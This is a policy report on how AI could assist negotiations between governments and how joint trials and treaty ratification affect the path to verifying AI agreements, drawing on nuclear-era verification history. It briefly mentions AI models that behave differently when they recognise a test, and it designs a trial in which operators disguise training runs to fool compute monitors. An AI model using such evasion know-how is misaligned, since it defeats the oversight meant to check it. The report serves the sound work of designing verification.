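AI could help two governments reach an agreement as well as verify it. How much consent this takes depends on how they use the AI. A government can use an AI assistant to prepare its own delegation without telling the other side. If each government sends an AI delegate to bargain for it, the two need a shared protocol with rules for how the delegates exchange offers and when an offer commits the government that made it. A neutral AI mediator works only if both governments trust it enough to tell it what they really want.

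### Preparing one delegation

Large negotiations produce more text than most delegations can read. Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026) reports that Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, told a conference session in February 2026 that 193 countries had negotiated UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which drew 55,000 comments. She thought AI could have helped by mapping each country's position. Forethought suggests starting with something simpler, an app that helps people think through their negotiating position without contacting the other side.

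In July 2025 climate negotiators from nine African countries met in Bonn and used AI to generate questions, combine their contributions and look for common ground. According to the World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations*, 91% of participants reported insights they would otherwise have missed, and coordination took 60% less time. This is weak evidence, because the people who wrote the article run the start-up that co-led the trial, and the figures come from feedback after the sessions. The article also doesn't report how many people took part or compare them with negotiators working without AI. The negotiators were preparing together, so we can learn little from the trial about rivals.

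The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, is at an earlier stage. Its MOVE 37 project plans negotiation tools for research, analysis, strategy and the live talks, where software would transcribe and translate. When the team presented the project at the February session, it was still interviewing diplomats and working out what to build. Robyn Scott, whose company Apolitical trains public servants, described a survey of 5,000 of them in which more than 90% saw great potential for AI in the public sector, but only 26% said they understood their own country's ethical frameworks. She also said many pilots had no systematic evaluation. Ministries may therefore start using assistants well before they can tell whether the assistants improve their results.

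### Delegates that bargain with each other

In Forethought's sketch, a negotiator openly tells an AI delegate what they want. The delegate reads the background documents, asks about anything unclear, and bargains. It checks with the negotiator when something important comes up, then returns with a proposal and an explanation of what it would take to get more.

Some businesses already use an AI delegate on one side only. Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small purchasing contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026). A supplier has to be willing to deal with a machine but needs no AI of its own.

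The same paper describes Project Deal, an experiment at Anthropic in which employees' Claude agents traded real personal belongings with no human involved in the bargaining. The more capable agents sold for more and bought for less than the weaker ones. Instructions also affect the results. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition in which entrants wrote and refined prompts for AI negotiators, which then held about 120,000 negotiations with each other. Warmth, dominance and planning affected the results, as they do when people bargain.

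Language models may also give in too easily. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared humans, language models and Bayesian agents (programs that calculate their best offer from probabilities) in the same trading game. The Bayesian agents bargained aggressively and often rejected offers, and the humans made concessions out of a sense of fairness. The language models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers. A government would not want a representative that bargains this way, though newer models may behave differently.

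A protocol can give both delegates the same rules, but it can't make them equally capable. Each government would presumably use its own best model, and the government with the weaker model would have reason to limit its delegate to routine matters or decline to take part.

The rules could also restrict what delegates may agree to. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states deploy agents that refuse any instruction that would break a designated treaty. The proposal concerns agents acting under an existing treaty, but governments could similarly bind their delegates to a jointly agreed text, which people would have to negotiate first.

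### A mediator that both sides confide in

Forethought's mediator talks privately with each side, or with its delegate. It looks for deals both would approve of and proposes them without revealing what either side told it. A trusted third party would run it. When the stakes are higher, both sides would instead rely on cryptographic security and code they can inspect. Governments would have the same doubts about the mediator as about a confidential AI auditor. A leak from the mediator could do more damage than one from the auditor, because it would reveal the worst terms a government would accept.

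Keeping a human mediator would reduce how much the parties need to trust the AI. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, suggest that a human facilitator could have an AI draft statements, then edit them before anyone else saw them. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes a system that prepares all the parties privately and simultaneously before they meet. Two governments that already trust a human envoy would have less to approve, although they would still want to know where the software stored their confidential information.

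### Why parties may mislead even a perfect mediator

Suppose engineers solve all the problems of security and bias, and both governments trust the mediator completely. They may still have good reason to lie to it. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied a buyer and a seller who each know what an object is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other. When the two ranges of possible values overlap, and every value within them is possible, they proved that no bargaining procedure can do all of the following:

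- complete every deal that would benefit both sides;
- make honesty each side's best strategy;
- leave neither side expecting to do worse than by walking away;
- work without money from outside.

An example from Manea and Maskin's *Withholding and Damage in Bayesian Trade Mechanisms* shows why. To put it in dollars, suppose a bicycle is worth either $50 or $300 to its owner and either $100 or $400 to a possible buyer, all equally likely. The table shows their combined gain from a sale.

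| | Worth $100 to the buyer | Worth $400 to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Worth $50 to the seller | $50 | $350 |
| Worth $300 to the seller | No worthwhile deal | $100 |

The mediator asks the buyer and seller for their values and tries to complete all three worthwhile deals. A $100 buyer gets the bicycle half the time, so they will pay at most $50 on average. A $400 buyer who claimed to be a $100 buyer would also get it half the time and pay $50 on average, gaining $200 − $50 = $150. To keep this buyer honest, the mediator must leave them a gain of at least $150, so it can charge them at most $400 − $150 = $250. It therefore collects at most $150 on average across the two kinds of buyer.

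A $300 seller sells half the time, so the mediator must pay them at least $150 on average. A $50 seller who claimed to be a $300 seller would receive the same $150 and give up a bicycle worth $50 to them half the time, for an average gain of $125. An honest $50 seller always sells, so the mediator must pay them at least $50 + $125 = $175 to make honesty as profitable as lying. Averaged over the two kinds of seller, the mediator pays at least $162.50.

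Any mediator, however capable, is therefore short by at least $12.50 per negotiation. Without a subsidy, the best it can do is let the least valuable deal, between the $50 seller and the $100 buyer, fail 20% of the time, so that a $400 buyer has less reason to pose as a $100 buyer.

The loss from failed deals can be modest. Myerson and Satterthwaite worked out the case where the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best procedure then completes a deal only if the object is worth at least 0.25 more to the buyer than to the seller. About 44% of the worthwhile deals fail, but they are the least valuable ones, so the parties lose only about 16% of the possible gains.

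The theorem also has limits that matter for diplomacy. A third government could pay the subsidy. A mediator that could check claims against a government's internal records wouldn't depend on honest answers, but few governments would open those records to it. Forethought accepts that misleading the mediator will sometimes help a party, but its researchers hope for a design in which lying rarely helps, helps only a little, or helps only in situations the parties find hard to recognise.

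### What the experiments measured

The best-known AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with 5,734 participants on social and political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member of a small group wrote down their opinion. One language model drafted many possible group statements, a second predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picked the winner. The members then criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it.

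Participants preferred the AI's statements to those written by human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. The groups were less divided afterwards, and the researchers replicated the findings with a representative sample of the UK population. The AI took seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes. However, after receiving the criticisms, the system tended to give minority views too much weight.

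The system uses predicted rankings instead of strength of feeling, which makes it harder for a participant to gain by exaggerating. But Tessler and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that it still relies on participants giving sincere opinions, and that people might learn to manipulate it through repeated use. The participants in the experiment had little reason to lie, because nothing they valued depended on the statement. The experiment shows that AI can write text that people with different views endorse, which is part of a diplomat's job, but it didn't test bargaining.

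Hale and Gratch (2026) studied something closer to bargaining in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*. They asked 164 Americans to play an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey, with GPT-4o playing an aggrieved buyer. Each seller had an AI mediator, an untrained human mediator or no mediator. The buyer and seller could negotiate over a refund, their hostile reviews of each other and apologies. Sellers earned more if they got what they had said mattered most to them.

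| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 54.2% |
| Untrained human | 50 | 58.0% |

These differences could easily be due to chance. A rough 95% confidence interval for the AI's effect compared with no mediator runs from 25 percentage points fewer failures to 11 points more. There was better evidence that the AI calmed the sellers. Their negative emotion fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a 0-to-1 scale after it intervened, although another AI model did the scoring. The AI also suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. That may be why it seemed to help the parties find better deals when they cared about different things, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance.

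Both mediators in Hale and Gratch's study could see what each side had said it wanted, which removed the problem that Myerson and Satterthwaite studied. An AI mediator between governments would not have that advantage.

None of these trials gave rival governments a shared AI mediator. Early in 2026, Tessler and colleagues still described using AI to mediate the text of international agreements as "more speculative" than using it in public debate. They said the parties would have to agree to use AI before the talks began, and might use it only for the first phase. Governments may have tried a shared mediator in private, but the sources for this report contain no public evidence that any have.

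### Does one-sided use help or hurt?

Adopting the easiest AI tools first could make negotiators less willing to accept those that are harder to adopt. If one delegation has an assistant that can predict how far its rival will go, the rival may get worse terms and become suspicious of any AI in the talks. Michael McQuade, who runs the Belfer Center's programme, acknowledged at the February session that such tools could give their users leverage and widen gaps in information unless many countries had them. Project Deal provides similar evidence, though employees swapping belongings is very different from a summit.

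One-sided use may still make agreement more likely, but the agreements could be less fair. Suppose the seller's assistant works out that the bicycle is worth $400 to the buyer. The seller can then ask for $399 and get it. If the seller always knew the buyer's value and could make a final offer, every worthwhile deal would happen, but the seller would take almost all of the gain. A government that later realised it had agreed to an unfair deal could refuse to ratify it or withdraw from it.

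The main argument for one-sided use is that it gives institutions practice. Forethought considers low-stakes negotiation good training for systems that will handle higher stakes, and recommends starting early because trust takes time to build. A foreign ministry that had used an assistant for two years would have software that was already approved, officials who knew its typical mistakes and an organised record of its own positions. This would shorten the time the ministry needed to adopt a shared mediator, but not the time its rival needed.

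That practice may come late in diplomacy. Forethought expects diplomacy to lag behind business because companies make money from faster and cheaper negotiation, while governments have less of that incentive. Heavy use of AI for negotiation could also be expensive, which would favour wealthy users. The evidence so far is consistent with a lag, since Walmart's agents were already bargaining with suppliers while the Belfer team was still interviewing diplomats. But routine purchasing is much easier to automate than treaty negotiation, so the comparison doesn't measure how slow diplomats are.

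Whether the practice is worth the suspicion probably depends on how evenly matched the two sides are. The United States and China both have strong models, so neither should gain a large or lasting advantage from an AI assistant. A small state facing either of them has more to fear from its opponent's AI, but it may also gain more from its own, because three delegates need more help with 100,000 pages than a hundred do.

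## Do joint experiments and trial periods shorten the path to trust?

A ministry that practises with its own AI assistant builds only its own confidence, but rivals can also practise together, testing monitoring equipment or inspection procedures before either commits to using them. Governments have run several such trials since the 1970s. Some contributed to treaties, and others produced reports that nobody acted on.

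### Two explosions in 1988

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It limited underground nuclear explosions to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries said they were keeping to the limit, but the US Senate didn't approve the treaty until 1990. In the usual account (e.g. Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017), the two sides first had to agree on how to verify compliance.

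Seismic stations around the world could easily detect an explosion of 150 kilotons, but the two governments disagreed about how well the stations could measure its size. Analysts used the formula

M = A + B log q + correction,

where M is the strength of the seismic signal, q is the yield in kilotons, and A and B come from past explosions of known size. The correction is needed because the hot rock under the Nevada test site absorbs more of the signal than the rock under the Soviet sites, so a Soviet explosion looks bigger than an American one of the same yield. When the United States set off 80 kilotons in Alaska in 1965, the Nevada formula put it at 300.

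According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), US analysts adopted a correction only about half as large as the seismic data suggested. Some Soviet tests near the limit therefore appeared to exceed it, and from 1981 to 1990 the United States accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

President Reagan wanted to use a different method, CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and how fast it shortens gives the yield. In December 1987 the two governments agreed to test the competing methods together in a Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists came to Nevada for an explosion on 17 August 1988, and Americans went to Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan for another on 14 September, about nine months after the agreement.

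The Nevada result was awkward for the Americans. According to press reports cited by van der Vink and Paine, CORRTEX measured the yield at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the treaty limit, while Soviet seismic stations measured it at 140. US officials said the explosion was within the limit. They could have been right, since the US government claimed CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, so a reading of 155 could mean a true yield of about 120 to 200 kilotons. But the same allowance for error would have made many of the Soviet tests that Washington had complained about consistent with the limit.

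Negotiators then spent nearly two years writing new verification protocols for the treaty, which entered into force in December 1990.

### Did the experiment cause the agreement?

*Joint Verification Experiment*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American institute that studies arms control, credits scientists at the two sites with developing the confidence-building steps that made ratification possible. It also describes the experiment as a product of the thaw that followed Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985. The dates support that, because the Soviet Union was already opening up before anyone proposed the joint explosions. In August 1985 it stopped testing for 19 months and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States joined. In May 1986 it agreed to let an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, help set up three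 seismic stations around its Kazakh test site.

Van der Vink and Paine place the main obstacle in Washington. President Carter had set the treaty aside because he wanted a complete ban on testing, and the Reagan and Bush administrations didn't want tighter limits. CORRTEX suited both administrations because it can't be used to police a complete ban. It needs a hole dug beside the bomb in advance, so it can't detect a secret test. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that some officials liked this because the more time negotiators spent on methods irrelevant to a complete ban, the easier it would be to hold one off.

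Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, and van der Vink for a consortium of seismologists installing stations in the Soviet Union, so both had a stake in the seismic side of the dispute. But Gaffney opposed a test ban, and Congress's Office of Technology Assessment independently concluded in 1988 that CORRTEX would not be significantly more accurate than well-calibrated seismic stations.

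The experiment probably did help with one part of the problem, because it let the Reagan administration show that its preferred method worked on Soviet soil. The White House statement on the second explosion, kept by the Reagan Library (1988), said the results "should allow the Soviet Union to accept its routine use". By then the two sides had also exchanged the yields of several past tests, which let each calibrate its instruments. The original treaty had promised that exchange only after ratification. The dispute over accuracy was holding up ratification, so the data that could have settled it were unavailable for twelve years.

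On this evidence, the political change came first and the experiment helped turn it into a workable text. Joint explosions would have been hard to imagine in 1980, and a Soviet leadership willing to accept inspectors might have reached some agreement without them. Neither side was giving up much by 1988, since each had tested its larger warheads in the two years before the limit took effect in 1976.

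In the 1963 negotiations over a complete nuclear test ban, Daley recalls, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept, not a seismologist's estimate. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. A joint experiment can reduce the doubt, but politicians still have to decide how much of it to accept.

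### Twenty years of practice with earthquakes

A much slower trial began in 1976. Two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, had left a meeting of seismologists in Geneva convinced that occasional meetings would never produce anything. According to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), they proposed a standing group with a clear mandate from governments. Seismologists from both blocs met in the Group of Scientific Experts for the next twenty years, through the worst of the later Cold War.

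Its main work was three worldwide tests, mostly using natural earthquakes. In the first, from 15 October to 14 December 1984, stations sent short lists of measurements, such as a signal's arrival time and strength, over the weather services' network. According to a progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1986), the Geneva forum that oversaw the group, most of the procedures worked.

The second test was more demanding, with stations now also sending full recordings of ground motion. The group agreed on it in 1987 and ran the main phase from 22 April to 9 June 1991. Thirty-four countries supplied data from 60 stations for 42 days, and centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington each analysed them. The group told the Conference on Disarmament (1991) that about a fifth of the 65,000 reported signals arrived late, and that analysts couldn't match more than half of them to any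 event. Competent scientists working from shared data produced noticeably different lists, and only about 40% of the events in the final bulletins appeared on all four.

The third test began full operation in January 1995 with one data centre, in Virginia, instead of four. NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that had taken part from the start, reports in *Monitoring a CTBT* (1996) that 45 countries were contributing after a year. Recruiting them was harder and took much longer than expected, and some needed money or technical help from others. NORSAR credits the steady improvement to small preliminary tests and a step-by-step approach.

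This time the practice overlapped with a negotiation. The United Nations adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, in September 1996, and the treaty's monitoring system took over the group's design and later its software. The treaty was still not in force in September 2026, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026).

The group kept going partly by avoiding the hardest questions. In 1986 some delegations wanted its work to take account of progress towards a treaty, and others said this was outside its responsibilities. Fifteen years after it began, it had still not studied how to use the shared data to tell explosions from earthquakes, though it described the question in its own report as crucial for checking a ban. Working on earthquakes kept the stakes low enough for rivals to cooperate, but left the most contested judgment to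 each government.

### A mock weapon and an unused agreement

Britain and Norway used role-play to lower the risks of working together on a much higher-stakes subject, the dismantling of nuclear warheads. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes exercises in December 2008 and June 2009 in which the countries swapped roles. Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played a nuclear state called Torland that had promised to dismantle a bomb, and British specialists played the inspectors. The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt-60 instead of plutonium, so nobody could learn how to build a real one.

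Engineers from both countries designed the detector together, and each country built one. It showed a green light if a sealed container held the declared material and a red one if it didn't, then deleted its measurements. Both prototypes worked. But the inspectors used equipment supplied by their hosts, and they only pretended to have checked most of it for tampering beforehand. The trial therefore left out certification and authentication, which would be central to any shared monitoring of AI data centres.

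In December 2010, Norwegian inspectors visited Britain's real nuclear weapons establishment for the next exercise. Their hosts had orders to put security first and to respond to requests rather than volunteer information. The inspectors left without understanding the building or its role in the dismantling process. They couldn't work out how material might be diverted or whether the hosts could fool the detector. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) concludes that the parties must agree on definitions and procedures, and discuss the facility at length, well before a visit. The team kept improving the detector and in 2012 tested it on real plutonium in Scotland.

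These exercises revealed faults that would have been far more damaging during a real inspection of a rival. They couldn't shorten anyone's approval process, because they involved two NATO allies with no treaty to implement.

The Trilateral Initiative brought together the right parties: the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear materials worldwide. From 1996 to 2002 they developed a way for the agency to monitor plutonium and uranium from dismantled weapons without learning secrets about the weapons' design. Shea explains in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the agency's ordinary inspections weren't suitable because the material was still classified. According to the IAEA (2001), ministers from both countries were still reviewing progress with the agency's head in September 2001.

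By then both countries had new leaders. In Shea's account, the incoming administrations decided to "call it a success, and walk away". Shea and Rockwood think the model agreement that remained could still serve as a basis for future ones. The political opening closed even though the engineers were well advanced, whereas people who argue for early technical work often say that such openings close before engineers are ready.

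### Trial flights under Open Skies

The Open Skies Treaty, signed in March 1992, let its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and photograph military sites. Suspicion was deep enough that Canada and Hungary had already flown a trial over each other's territory in 1990 and 1991 to see whether the idea could work. The treaty did not take effect until January 2002, after Russia and Belarus had ratified it, and members flew many more trial missions while they waited.

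The trials didn't shorten that wait, but they gave crews practice before it ended. Certification is also a useful model. The treaty limited ordinary cameras to a resolution of 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a truck. Before an aircraft could fly official missions, other members could examine it and its cameras and check photographs of test targets. Host and visitor shared the images from each flight, and other members could buy copies. The host could therefore see exactly what the visitor had learned, which is much harder to arrange when the inspection tool is software that draws inferences.

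### What the useful trials had in common

| Trial | What the parties shared | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Verification Experiment, 1987–88 | Access to each other's test sites, and past yields | New protocols, and a treaty in force in 1990 |
| Global seismic tests, 1984 to 2000 | Earthquake data | The design of the test-ban monitoring system |
| UK-Norway exercises, from 2008 | A jointly designed detector and swapped roles | No agreement to use it in |
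| Trilateral Initiative, 1996–2002 | Monitoring methods and a draft agreement | Nothing in use |
| Open Skies trial flights, from 1990 | Aircraft access and photographs | Official flights from 2002 |

Five cases can't establish a rule, and historians are more likely to write about trials that mattered. Still, shared data seems to have helped most where the dispute was about measurement. Access to each other's sites made the 1988 experiment more credible than two separate national experiments would have been. The experiment also introduced scientists who had never met. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet team in Nevada, later said its main result was "the chance for interpersonal communications with the American nuclear physicists".

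Low stakes made joint experiments easier to start but didn't get their results adopted. Building equipment together didn't either. The British and Norwegian detector is the best example, and its results weren't adopted. A better predictor is whether negotiators needed the results. Diplomats in Geneva needed an agreed measuring method in 1988, and the third seismic test ran while others were writing the test ban. Nobody had committed to act on the Trilateral Initiative's results, so the new governments could easily drop it.

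Trials can also lengthen the path to trust. If Gaffney was right, the argument over CORRTEX was useful to its sponsors because it took so long. A government that doesn't want an agreement on AI can keep asking for more tests.

### Joint testing of AI so far

Most joint AI testing has involved allies or companies and has examined how models behave rather than whether anyone is keeping an agreement. China was not a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that study AI risks. In late 2024 the network's American, British and Singaporean members ran the same tests on a freely downloadable Meta model. Small differences in setup changed the results, much as the four seismic centres had produced different bulletins. The network's later exercises covered other languages and AI agents.

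In the summer of 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's models, relaxed some safeguards to do so, and published the findings. This was real reciprocal access between competitors, but each company tested models that were already on sale, through an ordinary software connection, and neither had to open its data centres or training records. The exercise was closer to inspecting the mock bomb with cobalt in it than to inspecting a rival's weapons plant.

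Joint work between the United States and China has mostly not gone beyond proposals. At a Brookings event in October 2026, Kyle Chan suggested "selective sharing", starting with limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposed technical exchanges on how to build sandboxes, closed environments that isolate a model during testing, and on how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, was more doubtful. *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, quotes him as saying that arms control isn't a suitable framework yet, partly because negotiators lack the data for it. The lack of data is a good reason to postpone a treaty, but also a reason to run trials, which would supply some of the data.

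### What a first trial could measure

Daley regards the seismic group as an imperfect model because it took two decades and had an established arms-control system around it. He wants short cycles that the parties can revise, perhaps beginning with parallel national exercises or unofficial ones. Each should test what a monitoring system can detect, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives warning.

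Suppose American and Chinese engineers want to test a device that monitors network traffic between groups of AI chips. They rent a small cluster of ordinary chips in a third country and use it for harmless work. Over 60 days, the operator runs an undisguised job on 30 days and a disguised, scaled-down training run on the other 30, in an order the monitors don't know. The two sides take turns as operator and monitor, as Britain and Norway did.

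Catching all 30 disguised runs would not prove much about the monitors. A device that misses one run in ten has about a 4% chance of catching 30 in a row, so a perfect score can rule out a miss rate much above 10% but not one of 5%. With only ten disguised runs, a perfect score would be compatible with a miss rate of 25%. A false alarm rate of one honest job in 20 would look tolerable in a trial, but across 100 sites running one job a day each, it would produce an average of five false accusations a day.

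To measure leakage, the operator could randomly assign one of four secret designs to each honest job and have the monitors guess the design from the records they collected. Over 30 jobs, blind guessing would get seven or eight right on average, and 13 or more only about 2% of the time, so a score of 13 or higher would suggest that the records reveal something about the designs. The monitors should be free to use their best AI, because a real rival would.

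Combining several devices would help if their errors were independent. Van der Vink and Paine give a formula for seismic methods in which Z methods, each accurate to within a factor of K, are together accurate to within a factor of K^(1/√Z). Three methods that are each accurate to within a factor of 2 are together accurate to within a factor of about 1.5. An operator who is trying to cheat will look for a trick that fools all the devices at once, so the trial should include tricks of this kind.

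The 1988 experiment took nine months with equipment that mostly existed already, and the second seismic test took four years to prepare and produced 42 days of data. If the devices use mature parts, it seems possible to finish a first cycle of joint testing in about a year and later ones faster. Both countries could start without access to each other's sensitive sites by running their own software on the same recorded jobs and comparing the answers. If the two programs disagreed as often as the seismic centres did, it would be much better to find out then than during a dispute over a real training run.

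A reasonable goal for the first cycle would be a single report, signed by both teams, that gives the miss rate, false-alarm rate, warning time and leakage, each with its margin of error. Success shouldn't require perfect detection. Daley suggests agreeing in advance on how an evader might behave, disclosing who pays for the work and having independent teams repeat it. Where the details would help cheats, a panel that both sides trust could keep the methods secret and publish only the conclusions.

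The governments would also have to say beforehand what they will do with the result. For example, they could promise that a device which meets agreed error rates by a fixed date will be piloted at one real data centre in each country. That promise would be harder to obtain than the cluster, and either government could still break it after an election or a crisis. But it would make it harder to respond to a good result by asking for another year of tests.

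## How much delay does domestic ratification add?

Even if joint tests go well, the two governments still have to write, sign and ratify a treaty. Ratification is the domestic approval that makes a signed treaty binding on a state. Once enough states have ratified, the treaty enters into force and its obligations begin. Until then, international law only requires signatories not to defeat the treaty's purpose. Inspections usually start after entry into force, so for an AI treaty the whole wait would be part of the adoption lag.

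### Three approval procedures

In the United States, the president sends the treaty to the Senate, whose Foreign Relations Committee holds hearings. Two-thirds of the senators present must then vote in favour, or 67 if all 100 attend. The Senate can attach conditions, and the president completes the ratification afterwards. The Senate has no deadline, so a treaty can wait there for decades.

In China, the foreign ministry and other departments send the treaty text to the State Council, the country's cabinet, which passes it to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. The committee has about 170 members and acts for the legislature between its annual sessions. It usually meets every two months and decides by simple majority. It almost always approves what the leadership sends, so the leadership has in effect already made the decision in private.

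Britain's procedure is the lightest of the three. The government lays the treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days, usually five or six weeks, and may then ratify it unless either house has voted against ratification. The Commons can keep blocking a treaty by repeating its objection, while the Lords can only make the government explain itself. If the treaty requires a change in British law, Parliament normally passes the legislation before the government ratifies.

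### How long agreements have taken

| Agreement | Signed | Entered into force | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | August 1963 | October 1963 | 2 months |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | July 1974 | December 1990 | 16 years |
| INF Treaty, on intermediate-range missiles | December 1987 | June 1988 | 6 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | January 1993 | April 1997 | 4 years |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | September 1996 | Not in force | 30 years so far |
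| New START, on long-range nuclear weapons | April 2010 | February 2011 | 10 months |
| Council of Europe AI convention | September 2024 | Not in force | 2 years so far |

When a few governments wanted a treaty and had the votes, ratification took two to ten months. That is less than many estimates for getting software an American authorization to operate (ATO). If officials worked on both at once, an AI treaty ratified as quickly as the INF Treaty might therefore add nothing to the total delay. But the table leaves out treaties that were never ratified. Jimmy Carter signed SALT II, a limit on long-range nuclear weapons, in June 1979 and asked the Senate to shelve it about six months later, after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

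Ratifying New START added about ten months to a gap in nuclear inspections. The previous treaty expired in December 2009, and American and Russian inspectors didn't resume their visits until April 2011. Finishing the negotiations took about four of those 16 months, and preparations took two. During ratification, Republican senators led by Jon Kyl held out for money to modernise the nuclear arsenal, and the Obama administration promised about $85 billion over ten years. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26, with Kyl voting against.

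The Chemical Weapons Convention took four years to enter into force, partly because its rules required 65 ratifications, from any states, and then a 180-day wait. Hungary became the 65th state to ratify in October 1996, which gave the US Senate a deadline, because the convention would now start with or without the United States. The Senate approved it five days before it took effect. Russia, which had the largest stockpile, ratified only in November 1997.

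### Three inspections or seven

The test ban is the longest case in the table, and the dispute began well before anyone signed the treaty. By the time the 1963 talks stalled, Washington had already lowered its demand twice, first to 10 inspections a year and then to seven, but the Soviet Union would accept only three. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, written in March 1963, reported the American claim that the Soviet Union could conceal underground tests below five kilotons, but added that advances in seismology had made the insistence on inspections look unwarranted.

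In July the American negotiator Averell Harriman concluded that Nikita Khrushchev was ready for a narrower test ban covering the atmosphere, space and the oceans. Countries could monitor all three without entering each other's territory. The treaty took two months to enter into force, but the superpowers kept testing underground for almost three more decades.

Carter came close to a ban on all nuclear tests in the late 1970s. Nikitin (2016) writes in *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, a report for the US Congress, that Carter pulled back after hearing arguments that the United States needed tests to keep its weapons reliable. Talks resumed in Geneva in 1994. States without nuclear weapons now had leverage because the treaty barring them from acquiring such weapons was due for renewal in 1995, and they saw a test ban as proof of the nuclear powers' good faith.

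The Geneva forum worked by consensus, and India vetoed the draft on 20 August 1996 because it set no timetable for eliminating nuclear weapons. Australia took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which needed only a majority and adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty takes effect only 180 days after 44 named states have all ratified it, so any one of them can block it. All 44 were members of the Geneva forum and had nuclear power or research reactors.

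President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in September 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later. According to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*, Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to consider it until his committee had voted on two unrelated agreements that Clinton hadn't yet submitted. The treaty stayed in committee for two years. In the summer of 1999 all 45 Democratic senators demanded hearings, and one threatened to hold up other business. Trent Lott, the Republican leader, was confident that he had the votes to defeat the treaty, and he then offered a quick vote.

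The Senate voted twelve days after agreeing to hold a vote. It held three days of hearings, only one of them in the Foreign Relations Committee, whereas the INF Treaty had received 23. Defence officials argued that any test small enough to escape detection wouldn't matter militarily. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, replied that confidence in the American arsenal would decline without tests. The directors of the weapons laboratories spoke of "uncharted waters" but supported the treaty with safeguards and full funding.

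Once the Democrats saw that they would lose, they tried to postpone the vote. Sixty-two senators said they would prefer a delay, but a small group of conservatives, including Helms and Kyl, blocked it. On 13 October 1999, 48 senators voted for the treaty, 51 voted against it, and one voted "present".

The number of required states that have ratified has since fallen. Nikitin reported that 36 of the 44 had ratified by August 2016. Russia revoked its ratification in November 2023, citing America's failure to ratify, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. In a July 2026 factsheet, CTBTO (2026), the organisation preparing for the treaty's entry into force, counts 179 ratifications but lists nine required states that have not ratified: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Under the chemical convention's rule, the treaty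 would already be in force, but it would not bind the states whose tests matter most.

The CTBTO's monitoring network depends less on ratification. Over 90% of its 337 planned facilities are running, and they detected every test that North Korea declared. But states can't request on-site inspections, which were the subject of the 1963 dispute, in other countries until the treaty takes effect.

### Who decides that verification is adequate?

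Nancy Gallagher, a political scientist who wrote a history of the politics of nuclear verification, argues that monitoring capability alone doesn't determine what counts as "adequate" verification. As Daley presents her argument, technical evidence limits the range of reasonable answers, because instruments have detection limits and evasion takes resources, but politicians choose how much risk to tolerate within that range.

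His example is decoupling, in which a cheat sets off a bomb inside a large underground cavity to muffle the seismic signal. The method is real, but how much it would help a cheat depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and leaks of radioactive material. Opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions most favourable to the cheat and said that any remaining possibility of cheating ruled out a treaty. Supporters stressed how hard decoupling would be and what would happen to a government caught using it.

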